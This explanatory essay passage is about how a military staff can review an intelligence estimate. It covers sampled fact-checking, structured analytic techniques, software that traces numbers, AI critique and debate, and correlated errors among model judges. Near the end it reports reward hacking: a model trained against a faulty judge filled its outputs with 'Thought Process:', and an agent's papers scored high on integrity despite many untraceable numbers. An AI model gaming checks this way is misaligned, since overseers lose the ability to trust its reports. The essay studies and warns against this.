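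3. She examines all three key judgments (15 minutes).
4. She looks up two facts that the conclusion depends on, the northern bridge's load limit and the date of the reconnaissance report. She then draws eight of the other 28 lookup claims by lot and checks those (30 minutes).
5. She writes down what she did and didn't do (4 minutes).

She checks the judgments before the facts because a run of correct facts might make her more lenient, as a client's good record did with the senior auditors. This is a precaution, and nobody seems to have tested whether the order matters.

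A model could sort the claims faster, but it might treat "fuel for about three days of fighting" as a lookup claim because it contains a number. That figure depends on how hard the regiment fights, so the reviewer can't look it up in a table. When she is unsure how to classify a claim, she should put it with the judgments.

The new plan gives her weaker assurance about the facts. If her eight random checks find no errors, she can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at most seven of those 28 claims are wrong. Twenty such checks would have lowered that limit to two in 30. But she has also examined the three claims that determine where the reserve goes, and looked up the two facts most likely to undermine them. That seems a good trade for this estimate, though it would be a bad one for a list of supply depots that contains hardly any judgments.

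Her sign-off could read:

> I checked only 10 of the 30 factual claims and found no errors in those. I chose two because the conclusion depends on them and drew the other eight by lot. I examined the three judgments behind the recommendation but could not confirm any of them. I agree that the regiment probably means to attack, and put the chance at 70 percent before I read the draft. I also agree that the northern bridge is the likelier crossing. I doubt that the regiment needs four days, because that figure assumes no ammunition has reached it since the last report, and we don't know whether any has. I put the chance of an attack within four days at 35 percent. I read the other seven judgments but did not test them. If boats or bridging equipment move forward, we should reconsider holding the reserve back.

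The commander can now see which claims she confirmed, which she only argued over and which she did not examine. He may find this less reassuring than a signature, and she has recorded a doubt that may be mistaken. A headquarters that wants honest statements has to avoid punishing officers for reasonable doubts that turn out to be wrong.

### Testing a judgment that no source can confirm

The table shows five ways to examine the four-day claim.

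| Method | Question for the reviewer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse it | If the regiment could attack in two days, would we still hold the reserve back? | A minute or two |
| List what would have to be true | What has to hold for it to need four days? | Some knowledge of how such regiments resupply |
| Estimate it independently | What would I have said before reading the draft? | An officer who is able to make the estimate |
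| Look for contradicting evidence | What would we see if it were ready sooner, and have we seen it? | Time to search the reports |
| Score it later | How often do judgments like this come true? | Months of record-keeping |

The reviewer identified the key judgments by reversing judgments to see how much depended on them. A similar exercise can make people fairer to evidence. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty evaluate research about it. Telling them to ask whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had favoured the other side reduced their bias considerably more than telling them to be fair and unbiased, which did little. The reviewer could ask whether she would find the ammunition report as persuasive if the draft had used it to argue for two days.

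Listing what would have to be true can turn part of a judgment into lookup claims. Suppose the regiment needs four days only if its ammunition is as low as reported, its lorries are as slow as the draft assumes, and its commander will not attack while short. If she gives the first condition an 85 percent chance, and each of the others the same chance provided the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is

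0.85³ = 61 percent

The whole argument is not safe, even though each step looks fairly safe. She can check the first two conditions against reports and march tables, but nobody can look up whether the commander is willing to attack.

In a related exercise, the premortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) found in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* that it lowered people's confidence in a plan more than the other forms of critique they tried. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment did not measure whether their judgments became more accurate. Listing many ways for the regiment to be ready early can also make early readiness seem more likely than it is.

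A reviewer can compare the draft with an independent estimate. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including having them decide before they saw it. As a group, these measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it, and people tended to dislike the versions that helped most. Independent estimation also fails when a staff with no specialist relies on a model for that reason. In that case the reviewer should report that nobody in the headquarters could have made the estimate.

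Evidence tests a judgment only if it would be more likely under one answer than under the other. In symbols, if *E* is a piece of evidence, then

odds after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* | ready in two days) / P(*E* | needs four days)

Radio silence is about as likely whether or not the regiment is nearly ready, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the silence should hardly change the estimate. Suppose a patrol then sees ammunition lorries driving away empty, which is four times as likely if the regiment is nearly ready as if it is not. A reviewer who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the regiment is nearly ready at 80 percent.

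Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, applies this idea without the arithmetic. Analysts list the hypotheses and evidence in a table, mark which evidence conflicts with which hypotheses, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is one of the structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning explicit and less biased.

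Tests of this method have had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their existing view, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it on 50 intelligence analysts. Those who had learned the method did not follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who did not.

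Mandel and colleagues had more success with arithmetic. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61 percent. The task was invented and had a right answer that the researchers could calculate, so the gain may be much smaller for a real estimate of the enemy. But the procedure takes little effort. Three officers could each write down a probability that the regiment will attack within four days, and the staff could average them.

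According to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a RAND study by Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce, American agencies had not systematically evaluated whether such techniques work. The weak results are therefore a reason not to make a reviewer fill in a large table for every draft, but less of a reason to drop the table's main question, which is whether a piece of evidence would look different if the judgment were wrong. The auditors who had to document evidence both for and against a biased estimate did evaluate it better.

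Of the five methods, only scoring judgments after the event measures accuracy. It is feasible for official intelligence: David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them quite accurate and, if anything, too cautious. But the method requires drafters to state probabilities, and it is slow. If the events a model calls 80 percent likely happen only 60 percent of the time, a staff would need 30 independent judgments, or ten estimates with three key judgments each, to have about a 71 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The enemy may also react to the brigade's moves, so an attack that never comes does not prove that the forecast was wrong.

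### Using software to check the facts

The reviewer still spends half of the revised hour looking things up, and software could take over some of that work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a program can trace the numbers in research papers written by AI agents. Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. Of the 211 that were reported results, they could not trace 53 to a suitable source. Only six of those 53 had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 appeared there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

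The brigade's draft could contain the same kind of mistake if it gave the southern bridge's load limit for the northern bridge. A reviewer who searched the table for "60 tonnes" would find the figure and could pass the claim.

The researchers' checker therefore compares the words around a number with the labels in the results files. It repeats the comparison with ten decoys, made by changing the number's last digits, and certifies the number only if it matches better than every decoy. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

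| Test | Accepted of 158 traceable numbers | Accepted of 53 others |
|---|---|---|
| The value appears somewhere in the results files | 158 | 50 |
| The checker | 78 | 7 |
| A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, shown the likeliest sources | about 150 | 19 |

Of the numbers the checker certified, 92 percent were traceable. But it certified only about 23 percent of all results, and most of the rest were traceable too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend sending uncertified numbers to people instead of treating them as false. The language model accepted far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. Among the numbers the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

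If the same share applied to the brigade's 30 lookup claims, which is a guess, the checker would settle about seven and save about 20 minutes. It would need the load tables and report log in a form software can read. It also confirms only where a number came from, so a correctly traced figure would still be wrong if the reconnaissance patrol had misjudged a distance.

Software checks claims less accurately when they add an interpretation to a fact. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, the tool built on GPT-4.1 matched the researchers on 44 of 45 verdicts about true claims but on only 12 of 29 about misleading ones, and it labeled most of the rest verified. The participants, who could use the tool and study the data themselves, matched the researchers on 42 verdicts about true claims and 15 about misleading ones. The 29 verdicts covered only two claims, so the tool's accuracy could be very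 different on other misleading claims. This suggests the brigade could use such a tool to check the load limits, but not a sentence that infers the enemy's choice of bridge from a load limit.

How a tool presents its evidence also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three most relevant passages, and a third had a model's explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

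| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | about 84% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 81% | about 98% | about 60% |

People who read explanations were the fastest and just as confident as the others, but they accepted far more errors. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, partly because accepting nearly everything works well when most answers are right. But one wrong key judgment in the brigade's estimate can ruin the plan, so accepting nearly everything would be a bad strategy there.

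The gap was larger for answers that summarised or combined material, and on those, participants were significantly more accurate with the full article than with explanations. However, Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, so the result may not apply to explanations that argue both sides. They also recruited members of the public, who may be easier to persuade than trained analysts. A staff could still reasonably set its software to show the reviewer the relevant lines of the log instead of a paragraph on why the draft is right.

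### Critiques and debate

A staff could ask a model to criticise the draft's key judgments. The reviewer would then assess specific objections, which may be easier than thinking of them herself. *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024) tested a model trained to criticise computer code. The model found more planted bugs than human reviewers did but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

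Models have been less impressive at critiquing reasoning. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), professional readers rated a model's critiques of academic articles lower than the abstracts it wrote. The researchers called the critiques self-consistent but hardly insightful. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw in the method. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two proposals affected their choices. They also favoured specific detail and clearly described procedures, even when those features contained the flaw. If they judge estimates the same way, they could approve a draft because its timetable is precise and well explained, even though the timetable is wrong.

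In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. In an earlier experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from a short exchange of human-written arguments.

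*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims either after a debate between two AI advisers or after talking to one adviser. Debate led to more accurate judgments, by up to about 10 percent.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who used simple methods to check a model they knew was usually right. The methods gave no overall advantage, although arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, some with guidance from the same model. With or without guidance, participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. This is some of the most direct evidence that checking can raise confidence without improving judgment.

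In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Khan's debaters could quote from the story, and software verified the quotations. No such text exists for the regiment's intentions, so two models could argue well from the same thin reports without helping the reviewer decide which is right. The most useful result for her is probably that arguments for both answers help when the model is wrong. She could ask a model for the strongest argument that the regiment will be ready in two days, then check every fact in it against the log, which takes a few minutes. She should treat the argument as a list of possibilities, not as a second opinion.

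### How many opinions is a panel of models worth?

Staff might also ask several models whether the four-day estimate is sound and accept it if they agree. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, ten of the 22 participants treated agreement between tools as a sign that they could stop checking, and a few compared one AI tool with another without returning to the data.

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the programs and models that developers use to score answers during training, and finds that model judges tend to accept too many answers. In one study, a model judge accepted 34 percent of wrong mathematics answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10 percent of correct ones. The judges' errors also tended to coincide, so a second judge often accepts the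 same wrong answer as the first.

One of the studies they cite measured how much this matters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

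*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine model judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A staff could not raise that figure above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, by adding more judges like them. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. On the main test, the panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. On two other tests, the best single model beat the panel. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

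Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one of the two datasets, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave only as much information as about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of 11 that mixed leading models with weaker open ones did better, matching 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5 percent compared with 93.3), so adding weaker models to gain independence can reduce accuracy.

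Nobody has measured these correlations for military judgments. They could be higher, because all the models would read the same reports. If the log has the wrong date for the reconnaissance, three models with entirely different training could all arrive at four days. An officer with access to another source might add more than a fourth model would.

A second model can still help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent, but this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths of the errors, and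 the study is a small, single-author preprint that had to exclude some unreliable records. It supports the brigade's using another capable model to suggest problems, but not assuming that a claim is correct because the model didn't flag it.

### Could automatic checks make the trap worse?

Suppose a tool certifies all 30 lookup claims in a few seconds. The headquarters could then report that it had verified 75 percent of the estimate, up from 50 percent after the original review, although nobody had examined any of the judgments. Readers might well find the higher figure more reassuring. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating model answers relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations. Green ticks beside the verified claims could easily become another such cue.

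AI judges may have the same problem. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, a model judge rated one agent's papers 93 out of 100 for integrity, but the researchers' checker could certify only 14 percent of that agent's numbers. The judge had run only two or three number-tracing tests per paper, mostly on headline figures. The researchers suggest that the agent reported its headline figures correctly while many of its other numbers were harder to trace. They treat this as a hypothesis because their checker also misses many numbers that people can trace.

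The risk grows if developers train models to pass the check. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a faulty check depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can learn to exploit the errors. In one of their cases, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock phrases about reasoning, and after training, 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A drafting model trained against a citation checker would probably do something less extreme, such as choosing claims because they are easy to certify.

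On the other hand, a tool that checks load limits gives the reviewer more time to examine the enemy's timetable, though her headquarters may shorten the review instead. No experiment seems to have measured which happens. A staff can make the extra scrutiny more likely by deciding how much time to spend on key judgments before it buys the tool, and by reporting results for each kind of claim separately. A sign-off that reads "30 of 30 facts certified, 0 of 3 key judgments examined" is much harder to mistake for approval than one that reads "75 percent verified".

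Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a way to divide the review of many documents between a model and people. The model rates every item, and people rate a sample that includes more of the items on which the model's ratings predict people's ratings poorly. A headquarters that drafts dozens of estimates a month could use this method to send its officers more judgments than facts to review. The officers would first have to rate some of each, and their ratings of judgments are only opinions until the events occur.
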